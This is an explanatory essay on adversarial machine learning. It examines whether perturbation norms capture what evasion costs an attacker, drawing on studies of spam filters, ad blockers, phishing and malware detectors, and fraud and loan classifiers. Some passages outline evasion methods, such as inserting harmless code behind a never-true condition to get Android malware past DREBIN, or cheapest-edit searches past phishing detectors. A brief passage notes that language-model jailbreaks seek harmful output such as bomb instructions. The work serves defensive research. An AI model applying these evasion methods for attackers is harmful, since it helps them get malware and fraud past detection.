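Mu and Gilmer's explanation is that nearly all MNIST pixels are close to 0 (no ink) or 1 (ink), so a network can resist small changes by rounding each pixel at about 0.5. The network then still treats a background pixel as blank if an attacker raises it from 0 to 0.3, but it treats the background as ink if the whole image brightens enough to push it past 0.5. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) also reports that accuracy drops severely on these alterations for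 networks trained against perturbations, and that training on random noise gives better results.

The defended networks did better than the undefended one, however, when Mu and Gilmer replaced each digit with an outline of its edges, scoring 80 to 83% against 67%. On the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, training against perturbations also made networks much better at handling such alterations. The failure may therefore be due in good part to the unusual pixels of MNIST.

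Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, found the opposite problem, a limit that was too generous. They studied a network proven to keep the correct label on 87% of test digits under any L-infinity change of up to 0.4. But some changes within that limit turn one digit into another. They made such images by hand and asked people to label them. In 88% of cases, at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit. The network agreed with the human labels on only 12% of the hand-made images, about what guessing would achieve, because it kept the original digit's label, as its designers had guaranteed.

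For MNIST, a limit of 0.4 excludes a line drawn across a digit but still allows changes that turn a 3 into a 5. No other limit would fix both problems. Tramèr and colleagues prove that the difficulty is general. If a distance always placed images with the same label closer together than images with different labels, anyone could use it to classify a new image perfectly by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour. Constructing such a distance is therefore as hard as solving the classification task itself.

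### Attackers for whom distance can still stand for cost

Gilmer and colleagues exempt some earlier security research, including work on spam, malware and network intrusion. They write that the spam paper by Dalvi and colleagues limits the number of changed features but gives a realistic justification for doing so. The model in that paper is in fact more flexible than a count, since it can weight each change differently. Gilmer and colleagues also praise a spam filter designed to cope with deliberate misspellings, because spammers were using them at the time.

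They make another exception when discussing malware. A detector that attackers can fool may still be useful if it relies on features that are costly for them to alter. Companies already use imperfect detectors against unsophisticated attackers or to decide which files an expert should examine first.

With these exemptions, Gilmer and colleagues accept the basic idea of the cost argument, that an attacker may give up if the cost of evasion is high enough. They reject assuming a cost without looking at the attacker. Biggio et al. (2013) capped the distance and wanted it to reflect the attacker's effort, which is close to what Gilmer and colleagues ask for.

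The PDF experiment is a less plausible model of an attacker. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that malware authors would limit themselves to a few changes in the features that a defender happens to measure. Attackers consider those features only when it helps them, and they can rewrite a program in a vast range of ways without changing what it does. Some viruses encrypt their own code and vary the routine that decrypts it. Once an attacker has written the software for this, each new copy may differ from the last in most of its bytes with almost no extra work. The PDF experiment measures an attack by the number of keywords added, which describes a much more restricted attacker.

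The critique therefore most weakens distance as a measure of cost when the attacker can choose her starting point, make large changes with little effort, or reach her goal without fooling the classifier. It applies least when she has one particular input to deliver and loses something with each change. Gilmer and colleagues describe plausible scenarios of the first kind but don't measure what any attack costs, so they show that cost need not follow distance but not how often the two diverge.

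### Goodfellow's dissent

Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors about the test-set attack. They argued that a defence that raises ordinary test error should count as less secure, because a classifier that errs on more of the input space should be easier to attack.

Goodfellow replied that the volume of input space that errors fill usually matters less than how easily an attacker can find them, whether they also fool other models and whether the attacker can repeat them. The fast gradient sign method makes one altered image from each original. Together these images take up no volume, but an attacker knows how to find them, and an undefended network misclassifies most of them.

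He also thought that test data rarely resemble the conditions in which people use a model. It is too optimistic to assume that nobody will ever attack and too pessimistic to assume that every input is an attack. If a share p of inputs comes from attackers, and all errors are equally bad, then

expected accuracy = (1 − p) × ordinary accuracy + p × accuracy under attack

Goodfellow applied this to a defence for ImageNet that he had developed with two colleagues. The defence lowered accuracy on ordinary images and raised it under attack. It was the better choice only if attackers supplied at least 7.1% of the inputs, which implies that the gain under attack was about 13 times the loss on ordinary images. Another defence was not the best choice at any value of p.

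The calculation is a sensible way to weigh a defence, and it makes the test-set objection less decisive, since a small rise in ordinary error may be worth accepting. But it works only if attackers use the kind of attack that was tested. If they draw lines across the image instead, accuracy under attack could be much lower than the value used in the calculation. Goodfellow acknowledges that a smarter attack, or one under different rules, could reduce the accuracy of either model.

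### Small changes as a first problem

In his lecture, Goodfellow called the standard rules a "toy game" and compared their role to that of the fruit fly in biology, which is simple enough to study closely. He did not defend them as a description of real attackers. He also called it a misconception that perturbations should be small so that people won't notice them. The limit exists only to ensure that the correct label is known, as in his 2014 paper, so researchers should make ε as large as they can without changing that label.

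This is also why he preferred the L-infinity norm for images. He compared random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel, which leaves a digit readable, with the distance between real digits of different classes. In L2 the noisy copy was 4.8 from its original, while the nearest pair of different digits, a 4 and a 9, was only 2.83 apart. L2 therefore treats a change of digit as smaller than harmless noise. In L-infinity the noise measured 0.3 and the nearest pair 0.76, which is the right order. (The hand-made images of Tramèr and colleagues later showed that changes well below 0.76 can also alter the digit.)

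Carlini and colleagues, again including Goodfellow, gave a second defence of norm bounds in 2019. They conceded that these bounds are "highly limited" and don't match real threats. But they argued that a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom, so resistance to small changes is a necessary first step.

The argument that robustness to small perturbations is a necessary first step holds if an attacker who can make large changes can also do everything the restricted attacker can, but often they can't. The standard attacker can set each pixel to an exact value and usually knows the whole model, whereas a vandal with a can of paint has neither that control nor that knowledge. A model might therefore fail against tiny computed perturbations and still be safe from the vandal. Even where that first step is necessary, other problems may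 be more urgent, such as a site's failure to recognise cropped videos.

Gilmer and colleagues also objected that work on the toy problem had produced nothing of wider use. The best solutions trained directly on the measure being tested and didn't seem to help against other attacks. The CIFAR-10 results are a partial exception. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, also found a close connection between small worst-case perturbations and errors on images with random noise, and concluded that progress on one should bring progress on the other. This is a good reason to study small perturbations, but it concerns the model's reliability rather than the attacker's costs.

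Two forum discussions offer possible explanations for why so many researchers gave security as their reason. A post about the paper, *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?*, suggests that small perturbations may be popular because one short equation defines them and researchers need no knowledge of the application. Another discussion, *unsolved research problems vs real world threat models*, raises the possibility that researchers know they are working on an abstract problem but present it as a practical one to get their papers accepted. Both explanations are speculative, though the first is consistent with the many papers that adopted the standard rules without describing an attacker.

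Opinion has since moved towards Gilmer and colleagues on the practical question. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) accepts that simplified problems drive progress but warns against concentrating on any one of them. It also notes that designers of copyright filters can't assume attackers will make only small changes. Carlini (2021), in *2021 attacks that matter*, urged researchers to attack real systems under realistic assumptions, and noted that norm limits don't matter for malware.

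Meanwhile, the toy problem of resisting small perturbations has proved very hard. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) reports that progress on the RobustBench leaderboard has levelled off in recent years. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr (2025) describe the problem as largely unsolved after a decade of work.

Rando and colleagues also explain why the standard rules needed a starting point. If an attacker turns a photograph of a cat into a photograph of a dog, "dog" becomes the correct label, so researchers limited the change to keep the right answer fixed. Attacks on language models don't need this limit. If a model should never give instructions for building a bomb, any prompt that obtains them is a success, however little it resembles an ordinary question. Researchers therefore almost always let these attackers write whatever they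 like.

Yet Rando and colleagues regret losing the small, well-defined problem. They think attacks on real systems are worth publishing when the harm is clear, and that scientific work needs formal questions on which researchers can measure progress. They want papers to state whether they are attempting a real-world attack or scientific work. Gilmer and colleagues asked for much the same thing in 2018.

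### A real attacker who wants small changes

Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018) responded to the challenge to find a real case. In *AdVersarial*, they studied ad blockers that recognise advertisements by their appearance, and called them a "perfect example" of a system to which the standard rules apply. An advertising network has a particular advertisement to show and can't keep generating new ones until the blocker misses one. It wants viewers to notice nothing odd. Because the blocker runs on the user's own computer, the network can download it and study it in full.

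Tramèr and colleagues tested seven visual detectors and fooled all of them with slightly altered advertisements, logos or other web content. For blockers that examine a picture of the whole page, they designed a single perturbation that worked on nearly every combination of website and advertisement. An advertising network could therefore design one perturbation and use it many times, which the stop sign attacker apparently can't do.

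The example answers Gilmer and colleagues on the fixed starting point and on the value of subtlety, but it is less clear that the change has to be invisible. An advertisement with a faint pattern across it would still sell something, so an ad network that couldn't find an invisible perturbation would presumably accept a faint one. Websites had also been evading existing blockers without altering the picture at all. Facebook, for example, repeatedly scrambled the hidden page code behind its "Sponsored" label. Blockers that examine the finished page prevent this easier form of evasion.

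Ad blocking may therefore fit the cost argument better than the concealment argument. The ad network loses money if its changes spoil the advertisement or annoy readers, and probably loses more as the damage becomes more visible. Tramèr and colleagues did not measure that loss, so their experiments don't show which norm, if any, would track it.

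## Does cost rise with distance?

As is typical, the ad-blocking experiments don't measure what the attacker's changes cost her, but the cost argument depends on how that cost relates to distance. A minimum-norm attack finds the nearest evasion, which is not necessarily the one that costs the attacker least. Biggio et al. (2013) capped the distance instead of minimising it, so their model needs the cap to separate changes that are too costly for the attacker from those that aren't.

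### A filter with two prices

The spam filter with two features shows how badly both conditions can fail. Its weights are 3 and 4, the message scores 10, and the attacker has to bring the score below 0. Suppose the first feature counts exclamation marks, which she can remove at a cost of 1 each. The second counts mentions of the product, and each one she removes costs her 10 in lost sales. (As before, both features can take fractional values, and the changes below take the message exactly to the boundary.)

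| Attack | Change | L1 | L2 | L-infinity | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least L1 | (0, −2.5) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 25 |
| Least L2 | (−1.2, −1.6) | 2.8 | 2 | 1.6 | 17.2 |
| Least L-infinity | (−1.43, −1.43) | 2.86 | 2.02 | 1.43 | 15.7 |
| Cheapest | (−3.33, 0) | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |

Of the four attacks, the cheapest has the largest perturbation in L1, L2 and L-infinity. Ranking the four by L1 distance exactly reverses their ranking by cost. L0 doesn't separate the cheapest attack from the most expensive one, since both change a single feature.

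A cap on the distance misleads in the same way. Within an L1 limit of 2, the attacker can lower the score by at most 8, so the message appears safely blocked, although she could evade the filter at a cost of little more than 3.33. Within a limit of 3, a maximum-confidence attack removes three mentions of the product, which lowers the score to −2 at a cost of 30. An attacker with a budget of only 5 would remove five exclamation marks and lower the score to −5.

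Weighting each feature by its price, as Nelson and colleagues did, solves the problem. If aᵢ is the price per unit of feature i, the least-distance formula for L1 becomes

lowest cost = |g(x)| / max(wᵢ/aᵢ) = 10 / max(3/1, 4/10) = 3.33

The weighted sum is still a norm, so at least one norm ranks these attacks correctly. But nobody can identify it from the classifier alone, because the prices depend on the attacker's business.

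### The shapes a cost can take

Weights are enough only if each feature has a constant cost per unit of change. The table illustrates some other ways cost can vary with the size of the change, using invented costs for changing one feature by 1, 2 or 10 units.

| Shape of the cost | 1 unit | 2 units | 10 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional, 1 per unit | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Proportional, 10 per unit | 10 | 20 | 100 |
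| 1 per unit to raise, 5 per unit to lower | 1 or 5 | 2 or 10 | 10 or 50 |
| Quadratic, half the square of the change | 0.5 | 2 | 50 |
| Fixed, 20 per attack | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| A budget of 5 units | 0 | 0 | infinite |

A norm cannot represent a cost that depends on direction, because it gives δ and −δ the same size. Such costs are common in security. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, point out that removing a signature from a malicious program is easier than adding one from Microsoft. Costs also vary between features. For example, a spammer pays less for a new domain name than for a new server. Chen and colleagues therefore ask an expert to rate the cost of raising and of lowering each feature as negligible, low, medium or high. They then allow the attacker larger changes where the cost is lower.

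They illustrate the difference with four data points and a decision boundary. Under an L-infinity limit, which lets the attacker change each feature by the same amount in either direction, the classifier's accuracy is 75%. If one feature is easier to change than the other, and easier to raise than to lower, accuracy falls to 50%. The L-infinity limit overstates the classifier's security because it allows too little movement in the easiest direction.

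The attacker may also pay a fixed price per feature. In *Beyond Robustness* (2021), she pays once to unlock a feature and can then move it anywhere within a given interval. L0 is the special case in which every feature costs 1 and the interval has no limits. For L-infinity, every feature also costs 1, but the interval is narrow and the attacker has enough money to unlock all the features, so the width of the interval constrains her but her budget does not.

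Other costs are fixed for the whole attack. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) repeats the argument that altering files takes resources, so an attacker with limited resources can't make perturbations "arbitrarily large". But its attacker computes one perturbation and applies it to all her malware. If the computation costs $1,000 and she uses the result on 10,000 files, it costs her 10 cents per file, whatever the perturbation's size.

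Computing time is also a fixed cost, and as with HORNET, searching for a smaller change can take more of it. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022) measures an attack by its norm plus its weighted computing time, and reports that some attacks use a prohibitive amount of this combined budget. The choice of weight depends on how much of a hurry the attacker is in.

A budget is itself a cost function, though an extreme one. Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, write it in the language of optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as cheaply as possible:

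c(x, x′) = 0 if d(x, x′) ≤ ε, and ∞ if d(x, x′) > ε

They call this hard budget the most popular choice of cost, but work mainly with smoother functions such as (d/ε)ᵖ, where d is the length of the change and ε is the budget. With a budget of 3 and p = 2, a change of length 1.5 costs 0.25 and one of length 6 costs 4. With p = 10, the same changes cost about 0.001 and 1,024. As p grows, the cost approaches zero for changes shorter than the budget and infinity for longer ones.

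Kim and Kwon prefer smooth costs for statistical reasons, and one of their examples shows how abruptly the error rate can change under a fixed budget. A classifier must distinguish three equally common classes, each consisting of a single point, at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0). An attacker with an L1 budget of 1 can move all three points to (0, 0), where the classifier can only guess and is wrong two thirds of the time. If the third point starts even a millionth farther left, the attacker can't move it to (0, 0), and the error rate falls to one third.

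Some real limits are sharp. A mail server may reject attachments above a certain size, and a file just below that size is no harder for the attacker to send than a smaller one. Effort and lost sales seldom have such a cutoff, so a budget meant to represent them is only an approximation. Biggio et al. (2013) reduced this problem by varying d_max and plotting the whole curve, which doesn't depend on a single limit but still depends on the distance used for its horizontal axis.

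### The cheapest way past a phishing detector

*Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues, 2026) replaces distance with an explicit list of costs. The data are 11,055 websites, including 4,898 phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords or money. Each site has 30 features, each with a value of −1 (suspicious), 0 (neutral) or +1 (legitimate). The attacker may only increase these values, which means removing signs of phishing.

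Allagan and colleagues base the cost of a change on how long it takes. A change that a phisher can make within a day costs one unit, and one that takes several weeks costs four. Time matters because phishing campaigns are short. In earlier research that Allagan and colleagues cite, the median campaign lasted less than 21 hours.

| Kind of feature | Examples | One step up | From −1 to +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
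| Surface | where the links point, the site's security certificate | 1 | 2 |
| Semi-domain | length of domain registration, listing in Google | 3 | 6 |
| Infrastructure | age of the domain, web traffic, DNS record | 4 | 8 |

They trained four classifiers on three quarters of the sites. From the rest, they drew 300 phishing sites that all four had caught, and looked for the lowest-cost way to get each one past each classifier.

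1. Put the original site in a queue, with a cost of zero.
2. Take the cheapest version out of the queue. If the classifier accepts it as legitimate, stop.
3. Otherwise, add every version that differs from it by one more permitted edit, along with its total cost, and go back to step 2.

The search takes versions from the queue in order of increasing cost, so the first evasion it finds has the exact minimal adversarial cost. If it finds none, it stops at a maximum cost of 18.

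| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Median minimal cost | Share of edits on its three most-edited features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.7% | 2 | 96% |
| Random forest | 95.0% | 2 | 84% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 95.3% | 2 | 89% |
| XGBoost | 96.5% | 2 | 82% |

Every site had an evasion within the maximum cost, and nearly all had one at a cost of 4 or less. The median cost was 2 for all four classifiers, although they work quite differently. At a cost of 2, a phisher can change one surface feature from suspicious to legitimate or move two surface features by one step each.

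Over 80% of the edits fell on just three cheap features. For the gradient-boosted trees, these were where the page's links point, the certificate, and where the page sends the information that visitors type in. (The abstract gives this as a share of successful evasions, but the measure counts edits, and one evasion can include several.)

L1 distance would have been a better guide to cost here than the price list might suggest. Each step on a surface feature costs 1, so cost equals L1 distance among those features. No step costs less than 1, so the L1 distance to the nearest evasion never exceeds the cost of the cheapest one. A defender who counted steps would therefore also have found a median of no more than 2. Counting would mislead her about particular edits, though, because it treats a step in the domain's age and a step in the links as equal, when the first costs four times as much.

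Prices matter more when a defender chooses which features to use. Allagan and colleagues tested a set of eight features that were mostly about infrastructure but still included the certificate, which a phisher can get for free. The median evasion cost stayed at 2, and nearly all of the lowest-cost evasions began with the certificate. They then ruled out changing any infrastructure feature to its fully legitimate value. For the three tree-based classifiers, 17 to 19% of the sites now had no evasion within the maximum cost. The median for the remaining sites was still 2 because phishers could still use the certificate.

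### What the cost floor proves

Allagan and colleagues explain the agreement between the classifiers with a proposition about the cheapest single edit. Let c_min be its price, and suppose that a share α of the phishing sites that a classifier catches can evade it with one edit at that price. Then

share of caught sites with a minimal cost of c_min or less ≥ α

and if α is at least one half, the median minimal cost is no higher than c_min.

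Each of these sites has an evasion with cost c_min, so its minimal adversarial cost is at most c_min. These sites make up a share α of all caught sites, which gives the inequality. If α is at least one half, the median minimal cost is also at most c_min.

They conclude that no classifier can do better unless the features or the prices change. This goes further than the proof, because α depends on the classifier. A classifier that labels every site as phishing has an α of zero, since no edit evades it at any price. It is useless, but a useful classifier that relied less on links and certificates might also have a small α. Their corollary for several classifiers assumes that each has a share of at least α. The evidence that real classifiers meet this assumption comes from experiments with four classifiers on one dataset.

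The proposition doesn't explain the median of 2 either. With all 30 features, only 31% of sites could evade detection at a cost of 1, so the proposition sets no upper limit on the median. It does apply to a tested set of seven surface features, where 62% of sites could evade at a cost of 1 and the median was 1.

The median depends directly on the prices that the researchers assigned. Multiplying the surface prices by 2, 3 and 4 raised the median for the gradient-boosted trees from 2 to 4, 6 and 8. Halving or doubling the infrastructure prices left it at 2. Moving the certificate into the middle price group also left it at 2, because a phisher had other low-priced edits to use. In the eight-feature set, however, the same move raised the median to 3.

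The concentration of edits on three features depends much less on the costs assigned to them. When the cost of changing surface features was multiplied by 4, a step on a surface feature cost as much as one on an infrastructure feature and more than one on a semi-domain feature. The same three features still received 82% of the edits. The classifier's reliance on these features must therefore explain much of the concentration, which weakens the claim that "feature economics" determines robustness.

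Allagan and colleagues acknowledge that their units measure difficulty rather than money, and that the dataset is old. They also score the difficulty of each feature separately and add up the scores. A phisher who breaks into an established website gets its age, traffic and DNS record all at once, so the sum of the three scores is a poor estimate of how difficult the break-in was.

### Changing features and changing real objects

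The phisher edits a website, while the classifier works on numbers computed from it. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "problem space" for the real objects, such as programs or PDF files. Computing a program's features is easy, but an attacker usually can't work backwards from features to a program, because different programs can have the same features and some combinations of features don't correspond to any working program.

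A real change also affects features the attacker did not set out to change. To insert a function call, an attacker has to supply its parameters and import its dependencies, which may change other features. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features and write them as η, so the classifier receives x + δ + η instead of x + δ. Because the side effects can raise or lower the score, an attack that aims just past the decision boundary may fail to cross it, which is another reason to leave a margin.

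Because of side effects, a more distant evasion can take less work. Suppose a malicious app has a score of 10. One large block of harmless code would add 12 features and lower the score by 11. Two smaller blocks would each add two features and lower it by 5.5. The nearest evasion in L0 or L1 uses the two small blocks and changes four features. The large block changes 12, but the attacker has to insert only one piece of code.

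Pierazzi and colleagues tested a real attack of this kind on about 170,000 Android apps, of which roughly a tenth were malicious. One target was DREBIN, a linear SVM whose features record whether an app contains particular permissions, web addresses and other components. The other was Sec-SVM, a version of DREBIN that spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. The attacker knew everything about each detector.

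1. Find the features that count most strongly towards a legitimate label, and cut out pieces of code that contain them from harmless apps.
2. Insert each piece into a very simple app to see which other features it brings along.
3. For a given malicious app, rank the pieces by how much they would lower its score. Skip any that would add a dangerous permission or more than one new permission.
4. Choose pieces from the top of the list until the score is low enough, and insert them behind a condition that is always false, so that the new code never runs.

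Program-analysis software has difficulty recognising that the condition is false, so a defender can't easily remove the unused code. One version of the attack stopped at the decision boundary, while another continued until the score was well inside the range of harmless apps.

Both versions of the attack got every app past both detectors, excluding apps on which the code-editing software failed. Editing an app usually took less than 100 seconds and never more than about 33 minutes. Evading Sec-SVM required adding more features than evading DREBIN, as Sec-SVM's designers intended, but the finished apps had similar overall statistics in both cases. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that measuring the attacker's effort with a norm "overestimates" Sec-SVM's protection.

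Apps altered to evade Sec-SVM tended to have somewhat higher values on each statistic than those altered to evade DREBIN, so a larger distance went with a slightly larger change to the real program. This supports ranking Sec-SVM as harder to evade than DREBIN, but not a claim that changing twice as many features takes twice the effort. Software did the editing in both cases, and building it may have taken the most effort.

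Later work on malware has found the same problem. *PhantomCall* (2026) notes that changing features directly may not produce a valid program, and *REPLICANT* (2026) explains that computing the features often loses information about the program. According to *Phantomware* (2026), some malware has no working variant that evades a given detector, whatever algorithm the attacker uses. Such malware therefore has an infinite minimal adversarial cost, even if it lies very close to the boundary in feature space.

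Distance can also be large when the cost is small. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) argues that malware loses little of its usefulness as the perturbation grows, because the victim doesn't look at the file's contents. Biggio and colleagues argued in their 2014 chapter that larger files infect fewer machines. Both are plausible, and which matters more probably depends on how much the file grows, because a few added comments won't slow a download noticeably but many megabytes might.

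Some researchers still attack only the features. *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection* (2026), for example, puts the features on a common scale and limits the change to each one. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real evasion can exist only if some permitted change to the features also evades the classifier, so a complete search that finds no such change rules out a real evasion. If the search finds a small change that evades the classifier, the defender still doesn't know whether a working program has those features, or how much work it would take to write.

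### Measuring the price of a change

Researchers who have no figures for what each change costs often derive them from the data. *CaFA* (2025), an attack on classifiers that use database records, rescales distances because features have different ranges and equal changes can take unequal effort. *When Tabular Foundation Models Meet Strategic Tabular Data* (2026) considers people who alter their records to get a better decision. One version measures their cost by Euclidean distance, which treats features as independent. Another uses Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how features vary together, to discourage unrealistic changes to one of two closely linked features.

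Both methods avoid obvious mistakes, such as treating a one-dollar change in income like a one-year change in age. But you can't tell how much a feature costs to change from how much it varies. Age, for example, varies widely between people, but nobody can change theirs. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) allows any cost function in place of a norm, including costs for non-numeric features, but its users still have to decide where to get those costs.

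One way to test this is to pay people to change a feature and measure how much they change it. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, did this with 1,557 people in Kenya, where lenders use records of phone activity to decide who gets a loan. Participants installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. In some weeks, it offered them money to change one randomly chosen behaviour, for example 3 shillings for each text message sent. The researchers had also held focus groups to find the easiest ways of changing each behaviour, and discussed such methods with every participant.

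They assumed that the cost is quadratic. If changing a behaviour by δ costs ½αδ² and earns β per unit, a person continues until the next unit costs as much as it earns, so

β = αδ, or δ = β/α

A large response to a small payment therefore means a low cost. For each extra US cent offered per action, people sent 24.5 more texts in the week but called only 0.5 more people during working hours. On the quadratic model, sending ten extra texts would cost about 2 cents in effort and expense, while calling ten extra people would cost about a dollar, even though the distance is 10 in both cases.

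Björkegren and colleagues also found that people could change outgoing calls and texts more easily than incoming ones, and simple behaviours more easily than complex ones. Someone at the 90th percentile of skill found it 2.5 times easier to change their behaviour than someone at the 10th, so even cost estimates that are correct for the average person would be wrong for many individuals. Some estimates are rough. The response to payments for missed incoming calls, for example, was not statistically significant, and the data were too noisy to show how changing one behaviour affects the cost of changing another.

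In the quadratic model, cost rises with distance for each behaviour taken alone, and distance is most believable as a measure of cost in this case. Someone who sends twice as many extra texts spends more money and time. A spammer who spoils twice as many words in a carefully written advertisement probably loses more sales. In both cases, the attacker repeats one kind of action, and each repetition adds to the cost. If several kinds of action are available, a weighted norm can still work, provided that each kind has a constant cost per repetition and they don't affect one another.

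A similar experiment could test whether cost rises with distance in evasion attacks. Researchers could give skilled testers a spam filter or malware detector, pay them for each evasion, and record their hours and expenses. For spam, they would also send the altered messages and count the resulting sales. Comparing the recorded costs with the distances under L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity would show which norm, if any, ranks the attacks by cost. Having the testers repeat each attack on a hundred more messages or files would separate the cost of inventing it from the cost of reusing it.

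## Which costs and gains move an attacker?

If researchers had run that experiment and knew the cost of every change, a defender could calculate the minimum cost of evading her filter, but not whether anyone would attempt it. That also depends on what the attacker would gain and on costs that the altered input doesn't show, such as failed attempts and hours of preparation.

### An attacker who wants a profit

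In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso study classifiers for tabular records, such as a bank's fraud detector. They argue that distance is a poor measure of changes to such data and that the changes should be measured by their price instead. It is unclear whether raising a payment from $200 to $201 is a perceptible change, and switching the device from an Android phone to an iPhone has no natural size, but both have a price.

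Kireev and colleagues therefore replace the norm with a cost function c(x, x′), measured in money where possible. Their first attacker, whom they call cost-bounded, accepts any evasion that costs no more than a budget ε. Like the attacker in Biggio et al. (2013), this attacker stays within a limit and does not look for the smallest change, but the limit is on the cost itself rather than on a distance meant to reflect it.

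Their second attacker also considers what she earns. If a successful attack brings a gain of g, its utility is

u(x′) = g(x′) − c(x, x′)

She goes ahead only if the utility is at least τ, the profit she insists on. If altering the record doesn't affect the gain, this condition becomes

c(x, x′) ≤ g(x) − τ

Each input then has its own budget. Kireev and colleagues call this attacker utility-bounded.

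Suppose it costs $300 to alter a fraudulent payment so that the bank's detector accepts it. This is worth paying for a $2,000 fraud, which leaves a profit of $1,700, but not for a $200 fraud, which would lose $100. The distance can be the same in both cases. If the attacker insists on a profit of at least $500, she can spend up to $1,500 on altering the larger payment and won't attempt the smaller fraud even if the alteration is free.

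Using a single budget for all inputs can therefore lead a defender to focus on the wrong inputs. The table shows four invented payments and assumes the attacker is content to break even.

| Value of the fraud | Cheapest evasion | Possible on a budget of $250? | Worth making? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $100 | yes | no |
| $200 | $300 | no | no |
| $2,000 | $100 | yes | yes |
| $2,000 | $300 | no | yes |

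Robust accuracy at a budget of $250 is 50%, and half of the frauds are worth altering, but they are not the same half that can evade detection within that budget. The last payment looks secure at $250 but could cost the bank $2,000.

In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues had already compared the cost of a disguise with its value to the attacker. Kireev and colleagues write that researchers largely replaced costs with distances once work on images became popular. Their own paper returns to comparing cost with value, and bases attacks and defences on that comparison.

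An attacker who gets past the classifier may still lose the gain, so Kireev and colleagues suggest subtracting the expected loss from being caught later. If the bank reverses 90% of the fraudulent payments that the classifier misses, a $2,000 fraud is worth only $200 on average, less than the $300 cost of the alteration. The bank would have deterred the attacker without changing the classifier, so every minimum distance would stay the same.

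### Bots, payments and home loans

Kireev and colleagues search for profitable evasions in a graph where each point is a possible version of a record. Links join versions that differ in one feature, and each link is labeled with the price of that change. The search starts from the original record and repeatedly makes the change that moves the classifier's score furthest per dollar. It stops when the record evades the classifier or the next change would exceed the budget.

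This search is greedy: it never undoes a step, so it can overspend. Suppose the score has to move by 0.5, and one change moves it by 0.4 for $10 while another moves it by 0.5 for $15. The search picks the first because it moves the score more per dollar, but then needs the second as well, spending $25 when $15 would have been enough. In tests on payment data, the typical evasion cost the minimum possible, but the average was 1.8 times the minimum, and a few evasions cost over 100 times as much.

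They tested the attack on three public datasets, with prices that they estimated from hypothetical scenarios and, in some cases, from black-market prices.

| Records | Task | Attacker's gain | Prices of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| over 3,400 Twitter accounts | detect bots | number of followers | $0.025 to $2 |
| about 600,000 payments | detect fraud | amount of the payment | $0.10 to $20 |
| about 300,000 home-loan applications | predict default | amount of the loan | $0.10 to $10,000 |

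Some of these prices could not be expressed as a norm. For credit scores, Kireev and colleagues assume that each $10,000 spent halves the gap between the applicant's score and the maximum of 1. Raising a score from 0.5 to 0.75 then costs the same as raising it from 0.9 to 0.95, although the first increase is five times as large.

They attacked three kinds of classifier: logistic regression, boosted decision trees and TabNet, a neural network designed for tables. The averages over the three show how differently cost can matter from one application to another. On the Twitter data, the attack succeeded for 87% of accounts when money was no object and for 80% on a budget of $1,000. It succeeded for only 21.6% when the cost could not exceed the gain. Most of the accounts that an attacker could disguise were not worth disguising. (This comparison subtracts dollars from followers, so it assumes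 that one follower is worth one dollar.)

On the payment data, the attacker could change only three features, at a total cost of at most $20.30. A $30 budget therefore covered every change, and the attack succeeded for 56.6% of payments. When the cost could not exceed the gain, it still succeeded for 56.2%. Nearly every payment that could evade detection was worth altering, because the changes cost little compared with the potential gain. An attacker choosing among these payments would care mainly about how much each one is worth and how likely she is to keep the money.

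Her profit also depends on the classifier. Against TabNet, she could make nearly every payment evade detection, at an average profit of $125. Her success rate was at least 50 percentage points lower against logistic regression, but that model classified only 62% of payments correctly even without an attack.

For home loans, the average profit was between $400,000 and $600,000. This figure includes the entire loan as gain, which is right only if the borrower never intends to repay. Someone who inflates an application to get a house and then pays the instalments gains much less.

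### Defending the records worth attacking

Kireev and colleagues also trained classifiers on altered records to make them resist these attacks. They compared these with two simpler classifiers, an ordinary one and one that uses none of the features the attacker can change. The second can't be evaded under their assumptions, but it has less information to work with.

| Records | Accuracy, ordinary classifier | Accuracy, ignoring changeable features | Accuracy, guessing |
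|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter accounts | 77.5% | 77.3% | 56.6% |
| Payments | 75.5% | 68.5% | 50.0% |
| Home loans | 68.0% | 55.6% | 50.1% |

For Twitter accounts, a classifier loses almost no accuracy by ignoring the changeable features, so it needs no cleverer defence. The proposed training methods were tested on the other two datasets.

One method assumes the attacker has the same budget for every record. The other gives each record a budget of g(x) − τ, or zero if that is negative. If τ is $500,000, training does not protect a $400,000 loan, but it protects a $900,000 loan against alterations costing up to $400,000.

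Against the equal-budget defence, the attacker made substantial profits only if she spent more than the defender had assumed. For example, a defender who prepared for a budget of $10 suffered large losses against an attacker with $1,000.

The same defence was much less reliable against an attacker who adjusts her spending to the gain. It helped on the payment data, although at a budget of $30 it reduced accuracy so much that ignoring the changeable features would have been better. On home loans it was little better than no defence, and in some settings the attacker's profit rose. This is probably because using a single budget reduces accuracy to protect records that nobody would profit from attacking, while protecting the largest loans only up to a sum that an attacker would be willing to exceed.

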